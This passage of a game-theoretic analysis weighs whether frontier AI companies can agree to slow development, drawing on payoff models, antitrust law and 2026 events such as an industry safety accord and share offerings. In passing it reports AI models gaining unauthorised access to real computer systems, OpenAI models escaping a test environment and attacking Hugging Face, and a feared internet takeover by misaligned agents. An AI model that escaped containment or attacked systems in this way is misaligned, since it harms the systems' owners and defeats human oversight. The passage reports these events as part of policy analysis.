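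Within about a week, several company heads called for slower development, and Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Huamani and Chan note that these statements followed Coxon's resignation, but the timing doesn't show that he caused them. Pachocki had published his own warning two days before Coxon left. The resignation may have made it easier for leaders to say what they already thought.

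Staff might achieve more by organising. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers hold power they have barely used. Very few people can build the most advanced models, and an expert quoted in the commentary once put the number at perhaps 100. Losing them could be fatal to a company. Researchers could demand a formal role advising executives or lobby for a board representative. But the commentary acknowledges that leaders control the budgets, that one employee probably can't stop a release, and that other people, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign.

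In RAND's model, losing researchers would work like a penalty for racing. With the shared cost (c) at 1.5, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt if each company would lose researchers worth more than 0.1 to it by racing. A company would hold back while its rival races only if those researchers were worth more than 1.6.

Employees' threats to leave may work better for speeding a company up than for slowing it down. OpenAI's staff succeeded in getting Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 because nearly all of them agreed and Microsoft was ready to employ them. Researchers who want to slow down have a harder choice, because joining a rival would help it race and leaving the industry would end their influence over it.

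AI researchers and engineers may not stay scarce. By June 2026, Anthropic's AI was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and in September OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern. As AI takes over more of the work, losing the people who do it now may hurt companies less.

### The reply that companies act as if they had one aim

Defenders of two-by-two games can model a company as one decision-maker without believing that it is one. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory's assumptions can be unrealistic as long as its predictions are good. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he had calculated the angles. Similarly, a firm may behave as if it were maximising its profits, whatever its managers are thinking, because firms that behave very differently tend to go out of business.

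For AI companies, the argument would be that internal disputes don't change how fast a company moves. A company that slowed down too much would lose customers and researchers to its rivals until it sped up again or was no longer a serious competitor.

The behaviour of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 gives this some support. The companies have different founders and different reputations for caution, but after models from both gained unauthorised access to real computer systems that summer, both paused some of their work while reportedly continuing to develop more powerful models. The support is weak, because two internally divided companies might also respond alike to similar accidents.

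Friedman's argument works best in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a company that acts as if it had one aim might race or hold back, depending on how much it trusts its rival. Internal politics could affect that trust, for example by determining whose assessment of the rival the chief executive believes.

The argument is also weaker for disasters that have never happened. Companies that misjudge their customers lose money and may fail, but no AI company has failed because it caused a global catastrophe. Such a catastrophe could destroy careful companies along with careless ones. Competition may therefore favour companies that give no weight to this shared harm.

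In RAND's example, racing would then be dominant, and the companies would gain nothing by stopping together. It may be that no one at the companies has these preferences. Friedman's argument could therefore justify treating a company as a single player, but that player's payoffs could still be wrong, at least if the modeller based them on what the company's leaders say they want.

Competition also has to be strong enough to leave the companies little choice. A company with plenty of money can survive some expensive decisions, so its leaders can partly follow their own preferences. It is hard to know how far they can do this until one of them tries to slow down.

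The reply would be hard to defend if a company delayed an important model for months because its safety staff objected, while its rivals went ahead, and still kept its customers and researchers. It would also be hard to defend if a new chief executive or board changed a company's pace while its market and technology stayed much the same, because a model of internal power would then have predicted the company's behaviour better than a payoff table. The same would apply if companies with similar finances but different rules about who can block a release consistently moved at different speeds.

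## The objection that investors and governments change the payoffs

Even a company whose leaders and staff all agree doesn't fully control how much it will lose by slowing down. Investors can refuse to finance a company that falls behind, and a government can fine one that hurries. The payoffs in a two-by-two table depend on these outsiders, even though the table has no row or column for them. A modeller who assigns a payoff to racing alone has assumed, usually without mentioning it, that investors will pay for the race and regulators will allow it.

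Critics object that this assumption may be wrong, or may stop being true while the companies are still competing. Autumn 2026 is a useful test. In less than ten weeks, several company heads called for slower development, President Trump rejected the idea, consumers sued four companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down, and Anthropic sold shares to the public.

### How large a penalty has to be

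With the values used earlier for RAND's model (g = 1.6 and c = 1.5), an expected penalty, f, above 0.1 makes restraint the best reply to restraint, and one above 1.6 makes restraint dominant. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the company has to pay it.

When f is between those two values, the company should hold back if the probability that its rival also holds back is greater than (1.6 − f) / 1.5.

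| Expected penalty (f) | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 0 | No confidence is enough |
| 0.2 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 7% |
| Above 1.6 | None |

Even a penalty too small to stop a race by itself can therefore make up for a lack of trust. The penalty also needn't be certain, because a 5 percent chance of losing 20 has the same effect as a certain loss of 1, at least for a company that cares only about average payoffs.

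Investors can push the other way. Suppose they pay less for shares in any company that holds back, lowering its payoff by 0.5. Both thresholds then rise by 0.5, to 0.6 and 2.1. A regulator's penalty of 1.7, which had been enough to make restraint dominant, would no longer be enough, even though the technology and its dangers had not changed.

The effect also depends on what investors punish. If they punish only a company that falls behind its rival, unilateral restraint becomes less attractive but mutual restraint doesn't. The upper threshold still rises to 2.1, but the lower one stays at 0.1. An agreement to slow down together would protect both companies from being punished by their own investors.

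### Someone has to impose the penalty

Officials decide whether to impose a penalty, and they have payoffs too. Suppose a government announces a penalty of 2 for accelerating, and a company accelerates anyway. Punishing the company would deter others, which would raise the government's payoff by 1. But it would also slow down one of the country's leading companies, which would lower the government's payoff by 3 because it fears falling behind a foreign rival. The government therefore does better by not punishing the company. A company that can work this out will treat the announced penalty as 0 and accelerate.

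Now suppose an accident frightens voters, so that deterrence is worth 4 to the government. The threat of a penalty becomes believable, and restraint becomes the dominant strategy for both companies, even if the accident doesn't change their own rewards from speed. To predict what the companies would do, a modeller would have to include the government as a third player, with the penalty as its move, and study its payoffs as well as theirs.

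### Bargaining with rivals and backers at once

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described a similar problem for national leaders. A leader who negotiates with other countries also has to satisfy people at home, such as legislators, who can reject the result. Putnam called this a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at the first level, and at the second, each leader's backers decide whether to accept the deal. He called the set of deals that one side's backers would accept its "win-set". Leaders can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

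Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, some powerful people already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Putnam argued that neither their support nor the foreign pressure would have been enough alone.

The head of an AI company is in much the same position, with rivals at the first level and the company's board, investors and staff at the second. A government can also forbid what the companies agree to, or refuse to enforce it. Suppose two companies and their backers would all accept outside inspections and a limit on speed, but the government would accept only the inspections. The companies would end up with inspections alone. Someone who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that one of the companies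 had refused to slow down.

Putnam also distinguished deliberate defection from involuntary defection, in which a leader's backers stop them from keeping an agreement. A company head might sincerely promise to slow down, only for the board to replace them with someone who will move faster. In a two-by-two table, this looks the same as cheating. But the remedies are different, because a leader whose investors oppose the promise needs their support more than a stronger incentive to keep it.

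Opposition at home can also help a leader bargain. A leader can get a rival to concede more by saying that shareholders would never accept the current terms, whether or not that is true. If both leaders do this, they may fail to reach a deal that both sets of shareholders would have accepted.

### Seventeen days in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents that was just as badly aligned might be able to take over the entire internet.

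He also explained why he hadn't wanted a pause in 2023. Models were then so weak that researchers couldn't learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, so they would have had little use for the extra time. In 2026 he thought that another year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. In the payoff table's terms, he was arguing that mutual restraint (R) had become more valuable.

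His plan has three steps, and each depends more heavily on people outside the companies than the one before.

| Step | Who has to act | What Amodei wanted from governments |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators get ongoing access like an employee's | Each company can act alone, and Anthropic committed itself immediately | A requirement that other frontier companies do the same |
| Common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Support for kinds of coordination that are legally difficult |
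| Coordination with authoritarian countries | Governments | Negotiation, and realism about the difficulty of checking compliance |

Huamani and Chan report that, for the last step, he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to agree on. He thought a shared system for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

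Altman replied the same day, agreeing that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promising to give evaluators the same kind of access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Hassabis's support may commit Google to less than it seems. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* describes him as advising on models and research.

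On Monday 14 September, Altman gave more detail, saying that OpenAI now wrote a safety case, an explicit argument that it is safe to proceed, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Earlier safety policies had focused on the release of finished models.

A wary rival would learn more from Altman's reply than from Musk's, because Musk's three words committed him to nothing, while outsiders could later check whether Altman had kept his promise about evaluators. But neither reply reduced what a company would gain by racing while the others held back.

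Trump rejected a slowdown within days. A president who sees slowing down as losing to China is unlikely to punish a company for going fast, so the companies could reasonably expect almost no federal penalty for speed.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term.

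The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks into systems that it shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
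4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this work.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text creates no legal requirements, though it allows that laws may later require these measures. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

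The people involved disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### What the accord did to the cost of restraint

Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI. In RAND's model, f therefore stays at zero and g stays at 1.6. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma could keep every promise in the accord and still race.

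The accord might, however, lower c, the shared cost of racing, if its controls and audits make hurried development less dangerous. If c falls from 1.7 to 1.5, companies that would have raced anyway each get 4.5 rather than 4.3. But the same fall turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so companies that had been holding back would start to race and get 4.5 rather than 6. Companies are unlikely to have been holding back at these values, because at c = 1.7 each already had to be 94 percent sure that the other would hold back too. Still, safety measures that don't limit speed can make restraint harder to sustain.

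The accord could also encourage restraint. Regular meetings give company heads a chance to reassure one another, and outside auditors might notice if a company starts cutting corners. The mention of future laws might make some companies more careful now. But officials who agree with Sacks may see less need for a law, which would lower the expected penalty. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger.

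Putnam's theory could explain why the accord covers audits but not speed. Audits may have been the part of Amodei's plan that both the companies and the President could accept. But we can't tell from the signatures alone whether Trump kept limits on speed out of the accord or some companies didn't want them either.

### What investors did

Huamani and Chan list the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a slowdown and note that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been heading for share offerings that might break records. The two companies then made different choices.

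Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors, leaked in late September. Basu reports that in it Anthropic laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic went ahead with the offering on 19 November, with 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the price rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

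OpenAI decided not to offer shares to the public in 2026. Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from investors privately, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic's offering is evidence against the claim that investors abandon any company that talks about slowing down. They bought about $81 billion of its shares less than ten weeks after Amodei, its chief executive, called for slower development in an essay. The offering is much weaker evidence that investors would tolerate an actual slowdown. Some may have expected Anthropic to slow down only if its rivals did, and others may have thought that Trump's opposition had ruled out a slowdown. Nobody knows what price they would have paid if Amodei had not written the essay.

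Beyond that, the effect on restraint is conjecture and could go either way. Public shareholders can sell as soon as a company announces a delay, and staff who own shares can watch the price fall, which would raise the cost of restraint. But a company that has just raised a lot of money can survive a slow year more easily than one that has to find new investors every few months. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit.

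OpenAI's decision is just as hard to interpret. Staying private spares it daily pressure from the stock market, which may make a delay less damaging. But private investors who accept a valuation of $1.4 trillion presumably expect rapid growth too, and if OpenAI needs them again soon, they may have more influence than thousands of small shareholders. Companies also postpone share offerings for commercial reasons, so Altman's explanation doesn't prove that safety was the cause.

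Now that Anthropic has a public share price, researchers could look for the penalty that investors attach to restraint. Suppose the price fell 5 percent on a day when Anthropic alone postponed a model, but only 1 percent when its rivals postponed theirs as well. That would suggest that investors mainly punish falling behind. At a value of $1.75 trillion, the difference would be worth about $70 billion. The measurement would be noisy, because the price also moves for many other reasons. After its 17 percent rise on the first day, it dropped below $83 within a week, according to Terrats (2026), in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*

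### When restraint is against the law

In a payoff table, two companies are free to choose mutual restraint, but in the United States, agreeing to it may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

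A court might reject safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. Felstead gives the example of an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that price competition would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. A court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale, but a company can't count on that.

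The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk | Assurance for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak |
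| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate | Stronger |
| The companies formally agree to pause | High | Strongest |

The last column is an inference from how stag hunts work, but Felstead makes a closely related point. Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause effective, and a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

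The legal risk of a formal agreement can change the game. At c = 1.7, mutual restraint is worth 6 to each company and racing alone is worth 5.9, so the game is a stag hunt in which a company should hold back only if it is at least 94 percent confident that the other will too. Companies that decide separately will rarely be that sure of each other. A formal agreement could give them the confidence, but it might also lead to a lawsuit. Suppose, for simplicity, that only companies that keep to the agreement bear the legal loss. An expected loss above 0.1 would then make mutual restraint worth less than racing alone, turning the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 3.2, the expected loss would have to exceed 1.6 to have that effect.

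The problem extends beyond pauses. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also deter companies from testing models together, sharing safety information or pooling resources.

Amodei and Altman seem to disagree about what to do. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could hold certain conversations about safety. He said governments only had to permit these conversations, not take part in them. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin its work.

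Altman and Amodei may disagree less than it seems, because Altman could be right about how to begin and Amodei about what comes later. A company can write safety cases or admit evaluators without its rivals' agreement, but a common limit on the rate of progress requires the kind of promise that antitrust law makes risky.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said the company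 had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. Whether or not they succeed, the lawsuit gives company heads a reason to say less about slowing down, and players in a stag hunt find it harder to cooperate if they can't talk. It also shows that a friendly administration can't remove all the risk. Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal decisions about whom to prosecute, and that private class actions are also possible. Constantin reports that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so an American waiver wouldn't protect the companies there.

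Some critics don't want Washington to grant any exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Suspicion is reasonable because a safety pause and a cartel can look alike from outside, since both involve competitors agreeing to supply less than they could. Companies might also use conversations about safety to discuss prices or to design standards that newcomers can't afford to meet.

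Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He suggests that federal antitrust agencies explain which safety arrangements they would judge by weighing benefits against harms. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires companies to stop when their models reach specified levels of capability, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law would remove the antitrust risk of restraint and could also penalise racing, but Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. The White House accord probably doesn't have the same legal effect, because it doesn't compel anyone to do anything.

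### The reply that outsiders fit into the numbers

Defenders of two-by-two games can reply that a payoff is supposed to include everything that matters to a player. If a regulator fines a company 2 for accelerating, the modeller should subtract 2. If investors punish caution, the modeller should lower the payoffs for holding back. The calculations above do this, and the result is still a table with two players and two actions.

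This reply works when outsiders behave in a fixed way. For example, a tax on computing power that every company pays at a known rate can be subtracted from the payoffs without adding a player to the model. The reply fails when outsiders' actions depend on what the companies do, because no single number can then be subtracted.

Suppose a government would fine one reckless company but wouldn't dare to punish its two leading AI companies at once. With g = 1.6 and c = 1.5, the payoffs are as follows.

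| | No fine | A fine of 2 for any company that accelerates | A fine of 2 only for a company that accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone (T) | 6.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Mutual restraint (R) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mutual racing (P) | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Restraint alone (S) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Result | Both race | Both hold back | Both hold back or both race |

In the last column, the fine may not end the race, even though 2 is more than 1.6, because two companies that distrust each other can escape the fine by racing together. Each should hold back only if it is more than about 46 percent sure that the other will too.

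A modeller can still fit this into a two-by-two table by subtracting a different amount in each cell, as the last column does. That works if the government acts after both companies have chosen and the modeller can predict its response to each outcome.

Adjusting the payoffs to account for investors and governments doesn't work if they treat two versions of the same outcome differently. "Both hold back" is a single cell, but under antitrust law it matters whether the companies agreed to hold back or decided to separately. The modeller would need to add at least one more action, such as signing an agreement, to distinguish the two.

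The table also fails when the government has to act before it knows what the companies will do. Suppose it fines a company 5 if an inspector catches it accelerating. A 2 percent chance of getting caught is enough to deter both companies if each trusts the other to hold back, but the chance has to be above 32 percent if each expects the other to race. Now suppose the government starts with a 10 percent chance, the companies hold back, and the government cuts inspections because it decides they are a waste of money. Once the chance falls below 2 percent, restraint is no longer an equilibrium, the companies race, and the government has a reason to bring the inspectors back. Because each side's choice depends on the other's, the model has to include the government as a player.

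Companies can also try to change what the government does. With g = 1.6 and c = 1.5, two companies that expect to race get 4.5 each, and a binding rule that held both back would give them 6 each. Each would give up as much as 1.5 of its payoff to obtain the rule, even though it would keep racing until the rule came into force. A company that races while asking for regulation, which the employees' statement called for on behalf of the whole industry, isn't necessarily being hypocritical. But asking for a rule is a third option besides racing and holding back, and its value depends on whether the government agrees.

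## The objection that speed and safety are matters of degree

A company can slow down a little by testing a model for two more months, giving its researchers a smaller share of its chips, or releasing a new model to a few customers first. A two-by-two table cannot represent these choices because its only options are racing and holding back. Critics object that the table therefore leaves out the agreements companies would find easiest to keep. A modest slowdown can bring much of the benefit of a large one while giving each company far less reason to cheat.

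An invented example shows how big the difference can be. Two companies each pick a speed, s, from 0 to 1. A company's payoff is

s + (s − rival's s) − 1.25 × (s² + rival's s²)

The first term is the value of progress itself, and the second rewards a company for going faster than its rival. The last term is a shared hazard, which rises more and more steeply as either company speeds up.

A company gets the most by choosing 0.8, whatever its rival does. If the companies had to choose one speed for both, they would choose 0.2. A table with only these two speeds is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 0.55 for T, 0.1 for R, −0.8 for P and −1.25 for S. But they could agree on any speed between 0.2 and 0.8.

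| Agreed speed | Payoff for each company | Share of the possible joint gain | Gain from cheating (going back to 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.525 | 31% | 0.0125 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | 75% | 0.1125 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.45 |

Agreeing on a speed of 0.5 secures 75 percent of the joint gain and creates only 25 percent of the temptation to cheat. A company's own payoff peaks at 0.8, so slowing down slightly from there barely reduces it, while its rival benefits immediately. Close to 0.2, each further cut lowers the company's own payoff more and adds less to the joint gain.

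The middle speed is also easier to enforce. A penalty above 0.1125 is enough to keep both companies at 0.5, but keeping them at 0.2 takes a penalty above 0.45. Suppose instead that the companies played repeatedly and any cheating ended the agreement for good. An agreement on 0.5 would then hold if the chance of another round was above about 14 percent, while an agreement on 0.2 would need a chance above 33 percent.

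These results depend on the danger rising smoothly with speed. If most of the danger disappeared only below a speed of 0.3, an agreement to limit speed to 0.5 would be nearly worthless.

### From one choice to many

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), an early model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, treats safety as a matter of degree. Several teams each choose a level of safety between zero and one, and more safety makes a team slower. The team with the most capability after this slowdown wins, and its level of safety is the chance that the world avoids a disaster. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which states give up research capability for safety, has the same basic structure.

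In both models, each competitor chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing) and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of all its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed.

There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's capability is below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can increase as the gap between that firm's capability and the threshold widens. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because a model that is already too capable remains risky until safety catches up.

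Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. If both advance equally, both earn more.

### Leaders who wait and followers who catch up

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms race at all times. In the second, which they call pacing, a firm's speed depends on its position:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
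- A firm that is ahead may race to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, and then waits for safety or its rival to catch up.
- Two level firms race if they are below the threshold and match its speed once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race.

Pacing therefore requires the leader to give up its lead. It also doesn't always produce restraint, because firms that are too far ahead of safety would lose more by waiting than they would gain.

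To illustrate the trade-offs with invented numbers, suppose that at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 4 percent a month, and its rival's progress lowers them by 2 percent. Firms discount future profits by 3 percent a month, and safety advances at half of full speed. Whenever capability is ahead of safety, the risk of disaster is 1.5 percent a month.

First suppose that each firm must choose either full speed or the speed of safety and keep to it forever. If the firms start level at the safety threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm expects the equivalent of 67 months of its current profits if it races alone, 50 months if both firms pace, 40 if both race, and 22 if it paces alone.

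If the firms can change speed at any time, pacing can last, because if one firm starts racing, its rival will race too. The firm that started would then get about 40 months of profit instead of 67, less than the 50 it gets from pacing. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so the game now has the two equilibria of a stag hunt, and both firms prefer the one in which they pace.

The result depends on the level of risk. In the table below, the last column applies Fudenberg and Koh's conditions to these numbers.

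| Monthly risk when capability is ahead of safety | If firms choose one speed forever | If firms can change speed at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Deadlock | Only racing is an equilibrium |
| 1% to 2% | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 2% | Stag hunt | Only pacing is an equilibrium |

The 1 percent boundary is the extra monthly growth two firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the risk is lower than that, both firms prefer a race. The 2 percent boundary is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. If the risk is higher than that, a leader should slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing can't be an equilibrium. A firm that is level with its rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival would move ahead and create the same risk.

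In the middle region, it isn't enough for one firm to slow down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader gives up its head start in return for a short period of safety, and ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the beginning.

Delay also makes restraint harder to start. With a monthly risk of 1.5 percent, two evenly matched firms would pause together if safety needed less than about 10 months to catch up, and race if it needed longer. Companies that wait too long to discuss a slowdown could therefore lose the option, even though the danger would be greater by then.

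Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the boundaries would fall from 1 and 2 percent to 0.4 and 0.8 percent, so at a risk of 1.5 percent only pacing would be an equilibrium. At the same risk, only racing would be an equilibrium if safety advanced at less than 25 percent of full speed. In RAND's model, making a race safer can make restraint harder to sustain, but in this model safety research also shortens the wait.

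### When rivals can't see progress

Pacing depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that develop models in private and reveal them only after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unnoticed for the whole delay, and it keeps the lead it has built even if its rival starts racing too.

With the numbers above, pacing could survive a delay of up to about 31 months if the risk were 1.5 percent a month, but only about 5 months if it were 1.1 percent. Above 2 percent, pacing can survive any delay. Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

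Outside evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. The access that Amodei and Altman promised them could therefore make a slowdown more stable, even if it didn't limit anyone's speed.

This version of the model assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it. That is doubtful, since the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. If hidden systems are dangerous, a firm that cheats takes on some of the risk before it earns any extra profit, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival is then exposed to a danger it can't see or respond to.

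### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan measures restraint by how a company uses its computing power. In the model, each of three companies chooses what share to devote to making AI more capable, puts 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

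The first of the three companies to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a disaster at any of them destroys the value of all three. Slower development gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, so it isn't automatically safer.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
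| One company adopts the common rule alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 69 months for that company, about 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one company follows the rule, the reduction in risk is only 27 percent of what it would be if all three did. The company almost stops its capability research, but its rivals take only about two months longer than before. Most people would expect a company acting alone to sacrifice much less than this, and the chance of catastrophe would still be above 50 percent.

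How effective partial restraint looks also depends on the unit used to measure it. If every company cut its research by four-fifths, from a 50 percent share to 10 percent, the risk would fall to 52 percent, which is only a third of the possible reduction. But a 12-month delay achieves about 40 percent of the possible reduction with less than a quarter of the extra time. A moderate agreement would therefore appeal more to a negotiator who thinks in months than to one who thinks in computing power.

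Gan explains the gap between racing and the common rule by adding up the danger over the whole takeoff. At full speed the total is about 139 points, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it removes at least 0.25 points, while a racing company requires about 8.3. Most of the difference arises because a month's delay makes a racing company less likely to win the prize. The rest arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates.

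Adding competitors raises the risk. With two companies in the model, each uses 11 percent of its computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, each uses 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81 percent. A two-player model could therefore understate the risk even if it allowed every possible speed.

The White House accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because its audits leave companies free to choose how much research to do. Audits might still make companies invest more in safety. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if companies didn't respond to the extra safety by racing faster. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be about 4 percent.

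### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan assumes the 18-month figure and calculates the 69-month figure, so the comparison is less of a forecast than it sounds.

| Figure | Source |
|---|---|
| 18-month race, 75 percent chance of catastrophe, three companies | A worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| 50 percent of computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety | Assumptions |
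| How much a head start helps a company win the prize | Chosen so that racing companies spend 50 percent on capability research |
| 69 months and a 6 percent chance of catastrophe under the common rule | Results |

Gan starts from the assumption that companies spend half of their computing power on research, then works out how strong the contest would have to be to explain that share. The model therefore can't show that competition causes them to spend that much.

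The results also change with the assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule takes about 48 months, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates. If the race takes 36 months, the common rule takes 84. Below a full-speed chance of about 12 percent, no strength of contest can explain the 50 percent research share. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the danger from AI, although Gan points out that the chance should be higher during a race at full speed.

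The model probably overestimates how long companies would want to wait. In the model, each company cares only about its value at the end of the takeoff, so it loses no income from better products while it waits. A company that expected to earn billions from those products would want a shorter delay.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't last, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it sometimes could. The models differ on whether companies can react to a broken pledge. Gan's companies choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so none of them can punish a rival that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of that punishment keeps companies from racing. Whether a real pledge could last therefore depends largely on how soon companies would notice cheating and how quickly they could respond.

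### Finding something to measure

Companies can't agree to go at half speed unless they can measure speed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposes that they use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. A model that always narrows the next piece of text down to two equally likely options has a perplexity of 2, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

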